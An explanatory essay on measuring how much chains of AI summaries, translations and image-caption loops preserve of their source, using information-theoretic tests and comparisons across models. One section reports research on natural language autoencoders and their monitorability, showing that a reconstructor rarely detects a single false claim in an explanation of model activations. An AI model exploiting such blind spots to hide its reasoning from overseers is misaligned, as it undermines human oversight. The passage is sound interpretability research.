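Shani and colleagues asked a broader question, whether language models and people strike the same balance between compression and meaning. They used human judgements about categories rather than summaries, taken from three classic datasets with 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", in 34 categories. They took embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each word, from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together. They scored each grouping by adding the information it keeps about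 the items to the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. A lower score is better.

The models' groups overlapped with human categories well above chance. They captured much less of how typical an item is, such as a robin being a better example of a bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Yet the models' groups had better scores than the human categories at every number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

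The comparison of scores favours the models because k-means chooses groups to reduce squared distance in the model's own embeddings, and the score measures that same distance. People formed their categories for other uses, and those categories are inefficient only by this measure. Shani and colleagues note that they had no external variable to define relevance, so they used closeness within a group. They also found no correlation between a model's score and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The weak match with typicality is better evidence of a difference between models and people, because it does not depend on this score.

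### A standard written into the training

A natural language autoencoder has an explicit standard of what matters, whereas most summarisers' standards have to be inferred from what they write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it to describe *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes a text. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs z. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to reproduce h. The distortion is the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

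The training also contains something close to q. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries of texts by Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked Opus what a language model reading each text must be "thinking about". After that, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate reconstruction, while a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from moving far from its earlier way of writing. With a reward and a penalty of this kind, the best possible verbaliser would write z with probability proportional to

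q(z | h) exp(−d(h, z)/λ)

where q is the verbaliser before reinforcement learning, λ is the weight of the penalty and d is the reconstruction error (its logarithm, in the version they used). This is the rate-distortion rule with a q that already depends on the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries by Opus introduce unknown biases.

The researchers measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. It rose from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8. The explanations also became more useful for predicting known facts about the text or the model's behaviour. The researchers could also change what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote by editing an explanation. In a test with a rhyming couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, ran the original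 and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

Many of the specific claims were still false. For example, an explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to serve as a test of individual claims. If a false detail barely affects the distortion, optimising reconstruction does little to remove it, and the detail the verbaliser writes depends mainly on q.

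Šekrst and Geld (2026) generalise this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction shows that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly, because the reconstructor can learn to use a false sentence as a label. A final summary could work the same way if one moral marked all village stories and another marked all city stories. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing an explanation can change a model's behaviour, but argue that this does not establish what the activation represents. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" might change a belief, or it might act like an extra instruction in the prompt.

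Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap on one publicly released autoencoder, using the autoencoder's own reconstructor to judge which of two explanations better fitted an activation. When the wrong explanation came from a different conversation, the reconstructor picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. Its accuracy fell to 60.2% (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing, when the wrong explanation was a copy of the right one with a single claim made false.

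The reason does not seem to be a private code between the two copies of the model. When an unrelated model reworded the explanations, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far as it would have moved towards another activation's explanation. Denamganaï treats the verbaliser's own explanation as the true one, which weakens the test because such explanations often contain errors already. The altered claims were also all about the conversation, which anyone can check, rather than the model's plans or beliefs. Denamganaï proposes training with false rivals and rewarding explanations that rule them out, so that a single false claim would be heavily penalised.

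## Measuring whether the final summary depends on its source

Denamganaï's test, in which a reconstructor chose between a right explanation and a wrong one, can be adapted to summaries. An experimenter can show readers the final summary in a chain and ask which of several sources the chain began with. If readers do much better than chance, the final summary depends on its source. Chains from the same source also end differently by chance, so the experimenter needs to know how much they vary.

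### Several runs of each source

The experimenter chooses many sources, runs the same operator several times from each for a fixed number of rounds, and compares the endings. Suppose she runs four chains from each of the three village stories and rates the hopefulness of each final summary from 0 to 10:

| Source | Ratings of the four final summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Island | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 |
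| Bridge | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 9 |
| Bakery | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 |

For two runs of the same story, the squared difference in rating averages 1.33. For two runs of different stories, it averages 9. The *intraclass correlation* compares these two numbers:

ICC = 1 − D_same / D_different = 1 − 1.33/9 = 0.85

This is the share of the variance in the final texts that comes from differences between sources. It is 0 if runs of the same source differ as much as runs of different sources, and 1 if all runs of the same source agree but runs of different sources differ. It also works for whole texts if D is the squared distance between their embeddings.

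The result applies only to the property the experimenter measured. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the final texts kept the source's subject but almost no trace of its tone. The result also depends on the choice of sources, since three nearly identical stories would give a lower figure. At temperature 0, repeated runs of one source are almost identical, so the correlation is close to 1 even if the final texts from different sources differ by a single comma. The experimenter should therefore report D_different as well.

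Statisticians use the same design for the opposite purpose. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, they estimate a distribution by running a chain until it has forgotten its starting point, and they need to know when that has happened. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, start several independent chains at each of several points. This lets them separate the variance that remains from the starting points from the ordinary randomness of the chains. Their statistic is

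nested R̂ = √(1 + B/W)

where B is the variance of the averages for each starting point and W is the variance among chains that share one. A value near 1 suggests that the chains have forgotten where they began. For the three stories, B is 4, W is 0.67 and nested R̂ is 2.6.

With four runs per source, the average for each source would differ by chance even if the source had no influence. B would be about W/4, which gives a nested R̂ of 1.12. A common cut-off for such statistics is 1.01, and reaching it would take about 50 runs per source. With a few runs, an experimenter can detect a strong dependence on the source but cannot rule out a weak one.

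### Matching summaries to sources

The *source-identification test* can use more than one property of the source. The experimenter runs chains from 50 sources, then gives a judge one final summary and all 50 sources. The judge, a person or a program, picks the source that the summary came from. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

Fano's inequality converts the judge's success rate into a minimum amount of information. Suppose the sources are equally likely and the judge is wrong with probability e. Someone who has seen the judge's answer could find the true source by first asking whether the answer is right, which resolves h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits of uncertainty. If the answer is right, nothing remains to find out. If it is wrong, 49 candidates remain, which leaves at most log₂ 49 bits. The uncertainty that remains after reading the summary is therefore at most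 h(e) + e log₂ 49, so

I(X₀; X_end) ≥ log₂ 50 − h(e) − e log₂ 49

If the judge is right 90% of the time, this gives 5.64 − 0.47 − 0.56, or about 4.6 bits.

| Correct matches | Minimum information about the source |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.64 bits |
| 90% | 4.61 bits |
| 50% | 1.84 bits |
| 10% | 0.12 bits |
| 2% (chance) | 0 bits |

The inequality applies to the judge's true success rate, which a small test estimates only roughly. A judge who matches 45 of 50 summaries correctly might have a true rate as low as 78%, which would lower the minimum to about 3.6 bits. Even five correct matches out of 50 are good evidence of some dependence, because a judge who guessed would get five or more right only 0.3% of the time.

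### Why a failed match does not prove independence

Fano's inequality gives only a minimum, and the summary can carry much more information than that. If the earlier operator, with one moral for village stories and another for city stories, is applied to 25 sources of each kind, the final summary carries one bit. A judge who recognises the kind still has to guess among 25 stories and is right 4% of the time. At that accuracy, the inequality gives a minimum of only 0.01 bits.

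Asking the judge for probabilities helps. If q is the probability the judge gave to the correct source, then log₂ 50 plus the average of log₂ q is also a lower bound on the information. When the source is one of the 25 village stories, a judge who gives each of them a probability of 1/25 scores exactly one bit.

The judge may also misinterpret the summaries. For example, when one of the rounding rules turns 32 into 80, a judge that picks the starting number closest to 80 will be wrong. To guard against this, the experimenter can run each source ten times, train the judge on nine labelled final summaries per source and test it on the tenth.

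He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimate how much information a summary carries about its source without using a judge. They compute how probable a summary is given its own source, divide by its average probability given each of N sources, and average the logarithm of this ratio. The estimate cannot exceed log N. On FinanceBench, a collection of company reports, models with about 3 billion parameters already reached this limit, which the paper reports mainly for collections of very different documents. Such documents are so easy to tell apart that the measure cannot distinguish an adequate summary from an excellent one.

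The method covers a single round of summarising. Extending it to a chain of ten summaries would require the probability of the tenth summary given the source, which is a sum over every possible sequence of the nine texts in between. No model can compute that probability directly, so an experimenter has to run the chain many times and rely on a judge.

We can check either kind of measure by removing a known part of the dependence. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes a test that keeps each summary with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with one drawn independently of the source. If the original summaries carried I bits of information about the source, the mixture must carry between ρI − h(ρ) and ρI. With I = 4.6 and half the summaries replaced, the mixture carries between 1.3 and 2.3 bits. At the same replacement rate, a judge who was right 90% of the time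 should be right about 46% of the time.

### The no-source baseline

A summary can fit its source well even if the model could have written it without reading the source. The *no-source baseline* tests for this by giving the model only a title or a genre, such as "a story about a village whose harvest fails", and asking for a summary. If the model writes "A community overcomes hardship by working together", and a chain of summaries starting from the full story ends at the same sentence, the model could have written that sentence without any other information from the story.

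The experimenter scores the baseline texts and the final summaries the same way. Suppose readers find that 70% of the claims in the final summaries are true of the source, against 60% in the baseline texts. Only the ten-point difference is evidence that the chain preserved anything specific to the source. A summary that matches the baseline can still be true, because the villagers may really have helped each other, but the model would have written it anyway.

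*SUMONE* (2026) uses similar reasoning to train a summariser for software agents. The method hides passages of the agent's history and has another model restore them from the summary and the surrounding text. That model could guess some of the hidden content from the surrounding text alone, so the summary adds information only if it improves the restoration.

A title is itself part of the source, so it helps to separate its contribution. If T is the title,

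I(X₀; X_end) = I(T; X_end) + I(X₀; X_end | T)

The last term is what the rest of the source contributes. The distinction matters for the chains in which GPT-5.5 polished abstracts, because the prompt repeated the paper's title in every round. But if 50 sources have 50 different titles, the title alone identifies the source, so the last term is zero whatever the summaries contain. To measure what the rest of the source contributes, the experimenter needs several sources with the same title.

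### Names and paired sources

Names cause the same problem. "Riverside" survived in all 100 of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains from the library article, and that name alone would be enough to identify the article in a varied collection. If 50 stories have 50 different heroes, "Marta learns the value of community" identifies the island story with certainty and so carries the full 5.64 bits. But the summary is wrong, because it was the neighbours who had something to learn. Replacing names with placeholders helps only a little, because "island" or "potatoes" would identify the source just as well.

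*Paired sources* are two versions of a text that have the same title, names, setting and length but differ in one relation. For example, Marta gives seed to her neighbours in one version, and the neighbours give seed to Marta in the other. The words are nearly the same, so a judge cannot succeed by matching vocabulary.

With two equally likely versions, a guess is right half the time, and the summary can carry at most one bit about which version began the chain. Fano's inequality becomes I ≥ 1 − h(e), where e is the error rate and h is the binary entropy function. This gives at least 0.53 bits for 90% correct matches and at least 0.03 bits for 60%. The choice of alternatives can greatly change the result. In Denamganaï's test, the reconstructor did little better than guessing when the two explanations differed in only one claim.

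The experimenter should also record which relation, if any, each final summary contains. If both versions end as "A village shared its seed", the chain has lost the relation. If both end with Marta giving the seed away, the operator has replaced the relation in one of them. A judge would be right half the time in both cases, but only in the second does a summary contradict its source. Pairs that reverse a fact the model expects use this difference. Further pairs could vary who mocked whom, or whether the old seed caused the recovery, to find out which relations survive and for how many rounds.

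### Twenty texts, fifty rounds

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, used several runs per source. They presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They chose 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) each performed three tasks:

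- *Rephrase* the text without modifying its meaning.
- *Take inspiration* from the text to write a new one.
- *Continue* the text.

Each combination of model, task and text had five chains of 50 steps, for 1,800 chains in all. Programs scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length.

For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

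final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the intercept of the line, not mutual information. If s is 0, the initial value doesn't affect the predicted final value, and if s is 1, differences between the texts persist in full. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the *attractor*, the value towards which the texts move. The attractor is at I/(1 − s), the value that the line leaves unchanged.

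Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.42 and s is 0.3. The attractor is then at 0.6, with a strength of 0.7. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.27 after 50 steps. If the same line applies to another 50 steps, the text reaches 0.50. Each block of 50 steps multiplies the distance to the attractor by s.

In all 72 combinations of model, task and property, the fitted line implied convergence to an attractor. This is a weak criterion, since even a slope of 0.95 would meet it. The differences in strength are more informative:

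| Comparison | Difference in attractor strength (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| *Continue* over *rephrase* | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| *Continue* over *take inspiration* | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| *Take inspiration* over *rephrase* | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity over length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity over positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity over difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |

Attractors were weaker for GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama than for GPT-3.5, the smaller Llama and Mixtral. The smaller Llama's texts converged to a less positive value than those of four of the other models. Texts converged to a more positive value when the task was to continue a text or take inspiration from it than when the task was to rephrase it.

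In one example, the source was an angry comment in which a Vietnam veteran told someone that they were no friend of his. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the text still ended the friendship and mentioned Vietnam. The chain ended in advice about authentic relationships when the task was to take inspiration from the text, and in a farewell to a dead friend when the task was to continue it. A judge could easily match the rephrased text to its source but would probably fail with the other two.

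Perez and colleagues suggest that attractors are stronger when the instruction allows more freedom. To test this, they varied the size of the changes they asked the smaller Llama to make, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom strengthened the attractors for every property except length. Raising the temperature also strengthened them when the task was to rephrase the text or take inspiration from it, but not when the task was to continue it. They also compared two models before and after fine-tuning, which seemed to strengthen the attractor for toxicity and weaken the one for difficulty.

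Results after one round did not reliably predict results after many. When the models were asked to take inspiration from one source, Mistral's text was less toxic than the smaller Llama's after the first round, but after nine rounds the Llama's was much less toxic. The main patterns held with 100 starting texts and with reworded prompts, though Perez and colleagues ran these checks only on the smaller Llama. The toxicity result probably depends heavily on the five social media comments, because news articles and abstracts are rarely toxic.

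The final summary can still depend on its source when the attractor is strong. If s were 0.1 and the chains had no randomness, you could calculate the initial value from the final one, but you could infer much less if s were 0.5 and runs of the same text varied widely. An intraclass correlation would account for that variation and can be estimated from five runs per text. The study also measures surface properties of texts written by models from 2023 and 2024, and a news article could lose all its toxicity while keeping every fact.

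### Measuring retained information by resemblance

In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) studied actual summaries. They wanted to measure the information retained after n rounds, which they defined as the mutual information I(S₀, Sₙ) between the source S₀ and the resulting text Sₙ. They defined the loss as one minus this amount, which makes sense only if the mutual information is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

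They built 700 chains from more than 200 paragraphs of news, law, medicine, science and Wikipedia. In some chains, five people in turn wrote a summary of 50 to 60 words, each seeing only the previous summary. In others, a language model wrote all five. A third group had only two rounds, one by a person and one by a model.

Acharjee and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts, and an automatic estimate of whether the source entails the summary. Neither estimates the mutual information itself. The entailment score averaged 0.46 for chains of people and between 0.66 and 0.82 for the five models. Meaning also changed more per round in the human chains (0.24) than in the model chains (0.11 to 0.21). Acharjee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chains of models drift most, which contradicts their own results. The mixed chains scored 0.80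 and 0.82 for entailment, but they ran for two rounds instead of five, so they had less opportunity to introduce errors.

These scores compare each summary only with its own source, not with other sources, so they cannot show whether the summary depends on its source. If every chain from a collection of village stories ended at "A community overcomes hardship by working together", most of the sources might well entail it. The entailment score would then be high, but the mutual information between source and summary would be zero because every source led to the same summary.

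Another of their measures adds up −p log p over the facts in the source, where p is the estimated probability that a fact has survived. The sum is zero both when every fact certainly survived and when every fact was certainly lost. A better use of the data would be to score each final summary against all 200 or so sources and count how often its own source ranks first.

### Loops of pictures and captions

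Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, report what looks like an almost complete loss of the source. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from a prompt, then LLaVA described the image in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The loop ran for 100 rounds from each of 100 deliberately varied prompts at each of seven temperatures, giving 700 trajectories.

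The endings fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. A prompt about a prime minister studying plans for a peace deal led to a library and then to a luxurious room decorated in red. A further experiment ran all 16 pairings of four image generators and four captioning models from 40 starting prompts each, and the loops again ended in clusters of similar images. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the descriptions changed per round, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2%.

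The final motif, one of twelve, could still carry up to log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits about which prompt began the loop. Hintze and colleagues do not report whether the same prompt tended to reach the same motif, but their design would allow a test because each prompt began seven loops, one at each temperature. If the motifs were equally common and the prompt made no difference, two loops from the same prompt would share a motif about 8% of the time. A much higher rate would mean that the motif depended on the prompt.

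The number 12 also depends on the clustering method. When Hintze and colleagues analysed each temperature separately, they found about 15 to 20 clusters. Pooling the endings gave fewer, which they interpret as showing that loops at different temperatures share the same motifs. But pooling cannot remove existing motifs, so the pooled clusters must be coarser. Some of the 12 are broad, such as natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting.

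The motifs are not necessarily final either. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* that loops of up to 1,000 rounds sometimes switched to another motif several hundred rounds after they seemed to have settled. A loop of pictures also loses details that a summary could keep. For example, one starting prompt described a book in "a forgotten language waiting to be read", which is hard to draw and even harder to recover from a drawing.

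Hintze and colleagues suggest that the motifs reflect the photographs people put online, and compare the loops with human storytelling, which also drifts towards familiar forms. In *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026) accept the finding but object to the comparison, because the training images come disproportionately from Western and commercial sources. When they tried to reproduce works by the Bangladeshi painter SM Sultan with DALL-E 3, the results badly misrepresented everyday items such as the sari and the lungi. If a lungi disappears from a loop sooner than a cathedral does, dependence on the source varies with what the source depicts, and an average over 100 prompts would hide that variation.

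## Changing the model and the prompt

The tests for source dependence keep the operator fixed. They can establish that different stories end differently, but the same stories might have other endings with another model or prompt. An experimenter can check this by running every source with every model and every prompt, which statisticians call a *crossed* design. Fifty sources, four models and three prompts make 600 combinations, and five runs of each make 3,000 chains.

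All the prompts should set the same length limit, because otherwise the summaries they produce may differ only because of length. Decoding settings are harder to match across models. A temperature of 0.7 rescales each model's token scores, so it may allow far more variation in one model than in another.

| Where the endings differ | Example | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Between sources, in the same way for every model and prompt | The bridge story always ends in cooperation and the bakery story in a quarrel | The endings reflect the sources, or a response to them that all the models share |
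| Between models only | One model writes about community whatever the story, another about perseverance | Each model's prior |
| Between prompts only | "Give the theme" always produces a moral, and "Say who did what" always produces "Someone helped someone" | The instruction, which partly sets what counts as a loss |
| Nowhere | Every chain ends with a community overcoming hardship | A structure common to all the sources, or a habit common to all the models and prompts |
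| Between runs of one combination, as much as between combinations | The bridge story ends at a different moral each time | Chance, or chains that have not settled |
| Between sources, but differently for each model | Two models sort stories into the same groups but give the groups different morals | Each model's own way of responding to a source |

If none of the endings differ, the experimenter should add less similar sources, such as a bread recipe. Mixed patterns are likely in practice. Perez and colleagues crossed models with tasks and found that both affected where the texts settled.

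### Interactions

In an *interaction*, the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose an experimenter counts how many final summaries contain a moral about community:

| | "Give the theme" | "Say who did what" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% |

The second prompt lowers the figure by 40 points on average, but by 80 points for model A and not at all for model B. An experimenter who tested only model B would conclude that the prompt was irrelevant. If model B's figures were 10% and 90% instead, each prompt and each model would average 50%, and neither the prompt nor the model would seem to matter.

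Interactions between source and model affect how we should interpret source dependence. Write O for the operator behind a summary. In a crossed design the source is independent of O, and the chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(X₀; X_end | O) = I(X₀; X_end) + I(X₀; O | X_end)

The left side is the information a summary carries for a reader who knows which operator wrote it. The first term on the right is the information it carries for a reader who doesn't know. The second is what that reader would gain by finding out.

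Suppose one model gives village stories the moral about community and city stories the moral about ambition, while a second model does the reverse. Each model's summaries carry one bit about the source, but the pooled summaries carry none because the models label the same difference between sources in opposite ways. The whole bit is therefore in the last term. A high I(X₀; X_end) is better evidence that the summaries describe their sources, although models that share arbitrary labels would also produce it.

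### Models, languages and prompts in translation chains

Mohamed and colleagues crossed models with languages in chains of translation. They took 150 short texts from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024. In each of 100 rounds, a model translated the English text into another language and back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged what share of the claims in the result the original text supported. For the news articles, the average rates at which this score fell were:

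| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These rates are useful for ranking the conditions, but they cannot be the average loss per round over a whole chain. The score is at most 1, so a steady loss of 0.038 per round would bring it to zero by round 27.

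The effect of language depends on the model. Replacing French with Thai raised the rate by 0.014 for Llama and by 0.031 for Mistral. In all three collections, Llama lost accuracy faster through Chinese than through Vietnamese, while Mistral lost it faster through Vietnamese. The standard errors are about half the size of the estimates, so none of these comparisons is reliable alone.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the losses depend on how closely a language resembles English and how much of it the model's training data contained. The alphabet alone cannot explain them, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters and Mistral did about as badly with it as with Chinese. When the program chose Llama or Mistral at random for each translation, the rate for French was 0.007, no better than Mistral's own. The rate for Thai was 0.035, between the two models' separate rates.

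Llama was tested with three prompts, ranging from a bare request to a detailed list that forbade any omission or addition. Each prompt was tried on 30 news articles, and the stricter the prompt, the more of the original survived. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at 1 it kept falling.

Only Llama received all three prompts, so we do not know whether a strict prompt would help Mistral as much. In the main comparison, each model ran with its own default decoding settings, which may explain part of the difference between them.

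The experiment measures how far a text has moved from its source, not what the final text describes. One of Llama's chains through Thai began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. After 100 rounds, the text described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. Another model could lose as many facts and end with a different accident. In chains through several languages, about 4% of claims still matched the source at round 100 in all three settings, but similar scores do not mean that the chains reached the same text.

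### Why agreement between models can be weak evidence

Suppose models from four companies all end the island story with "A community overcomes hardship by working together", and each model writes this moral with probability 0.9 if the story supports it and 0.3 if it doesn't. One model's answer then favours the view that the story supports the moral by 3 to 1. Four answers favour it by 3⁴, or 81, to 1 if they are independent, but they may not be.

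Now suppose there is some chance that the models share a habit so completely that they all give the same answer. The evidence becomes much weaker:

| Models that all write the moral | Always independent | 10% chance of a shared habit | 50% chance of a shared habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 6.6 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

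If there is a 10% chance that the models share a habit, unanimity among 20 models is weaker evidence that the story supports the moral than unanimity among four. Even if the story does support it, 20 independent models would all write the moral only 12% of the time, so their agreement starts to suggest that they are not independent.

Models can share habits because developers train them on much of the same web text. In *post-training*, the later stage that uses example answers and ratings, companies may reward the same confident or uplifting style. Models also learn from one another's writing when developers train one model on another's answers, or when model-written pages end up in training data collected from the web.

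Using models from different companies may do little to solve this. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one measure, a model's design predicted similarity in the middle layers better than its company or the origin of its training data did. The designs differed in whether the model processes each word using only the words before it or the words on both sides. A second measure was inconclusive. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity reliably appear between independently trained models.

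Agreement in scores is even weaker evidence. In a student paper, *Meaning and Word Overlap in AI Summaries*, Mhaiskar (2025) had ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 summarise 100 CNN articles. The models' average similarity scores ranged only from 0.586 to 0.595, and Mhaiskar concluded that their training data must be alike. But the scores appear to compare each summary with its article, not with the other summaries, and two summaries can be equally similar to an article while covering different parts of it. The models also received the same articles and prompt, either of which could make their scores rise and fall together.

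### Rhythms in 15 countries

Shared exposure has a similar effect on people. Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, ran chains of rhythms with 39 groups in 15 countries. Each chain began with a two-second pattern of three clicks at random intervals, played on repeat. A participant tapped along, and their taps became the next rhythm they had to copy. The researchers compared the groups' rhythms after five rounds. Every group had the same task and the same range of random starts, so the main difference was who did the copying.

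In every group, the rhythms clustered near simple ratios between the three intervals. All 39 groups had peaks at 1:1:1 and 1:1:2, but the other peaks varied by group. The 3:3:2 rhythm was strongest among dancers from Sagele, a village in Mali, where it featured in 46% of the excerpts the researchers recorded. Traditional musicians in Bulgaria, Turkey and Botswana favoured 2:2:3. A peak at 7:2:3 was stronger in the three Malian groups than elsewhere, and Malian drummers recognised it as the Maraka, a popular local dance.

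The choice of groups helps to rule out some causes. Malian musicians, dancers and students speak nearly the same languages but ended at different rhythms, so language cannot explain those differences. Musicians tapped more precisely than other people, but in South Korea, Japan and the United States, players of Western music and non-musician students did not end at significantly different rhythms. Likewise, a more capable language model may copy more accurately without having a different prior.

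University students from different countries were more alike than other groups from those countries were. Students and people recruited online also resembled participants in the US. Jacoby and colleagues think exposure to globalised culture is the likely reason. If researchers had tested only students, they would have found more agreement and might have mistaken it for a human universal. Commercial language models may be a similarly narrow sample.

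Testing a wider range of groups narrowed the possible explanations, but even the peaks that all 39 groups share still have more than one. People may have an inborn preference for simple ratios, they may reproduce the music around them, or regular movements may make such rhythms easier to produce.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Shared training is less of a problem if what it teaches models is true. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks converge because they are all learning the statistics of the same reality. On this view, a vision model and a language model should learn to represent things similarly, even though one learns from pictures and the other from words.

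They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world where pictures and words each record every event in a one-to-one code. Certain networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to a and b equals, up to a constant,

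PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is the *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If blight and hunger each occur in 10% of time periods and together in 4%, their pointwise mutual information is log 4. One-to-one codes preserve probabilities, so pictures and words give the same value.

Real descriptions are not one-to-one. A summary leaves things out on purpose, and Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. They suggest that representations might agree only as far as the inputs share information. They also acknowledge that representations might instead agree because researchers share preferences and hardware and often try to make systems resemble people.

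The usual test uses 1,024 captioned photographs. For each one, it finds the ten closest photographs in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model, then measures how far the two sets overlap. Chance gives a score of about 0.01, and the maximum is 1. Huh and colleagues report a highest score of 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, and leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

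Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the test detects only broad categories. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matches it to others of the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for pictures and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs of models of the same kind kept their agreement. The score for pictures and text stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection.

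Large networks can also look similar by chance. Wider networks get higher scores on some measures, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to choose from when reporting the best match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the photographs to measure the scores chance produces. After this correction, the correlation between a model's language ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close to one another, though not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that, among about a thousand items, agreement on ten neighbours is still agreement on coarse categories.

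Newer models also provide some support for the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues found that better language models no longer agreed more with vision models, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists if the captions are clean and detailed. Across 21 language models, agreement with vision models correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. When a language model summarised the captions to a tenth of their length, overall agreement fell, but the correlation was still 0.59. A single round of summarising can therefore preserve some of the structure that text shares with pictures. With detailed captions, agreement between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

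Researchers also disagree about how to interpret agreement between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation as unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores do not establish what a representation is about, so some apparent convergence could be spurious correlation.

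If several models share broad categories because those categories reflect the world, they might all correctly recognise the island story as one about hardship and recovery. But the evidence for convergence is weakest for finer points, such as who was right about the seed. Models with similar representations can also write different summaries if post-training gave them different standards of what matters.

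### Making summarisers differ for a known reason

Instead of collecting models that happen to be available, an experimenter can choose pairs that differ in a known way.

| Comparison | What changes | What may stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | Post-training | The original training text |
| The same model working in two languages | The language of the text and prompt | The weights, and habits that carry over between languages |
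| Models trained on text from different periods | The writing, and the ideas common at the time | Older stories that later writers repeated |
| Small models trained on controlled corpora | Whatever the experimenter varies in the training text | The network's design and training method |

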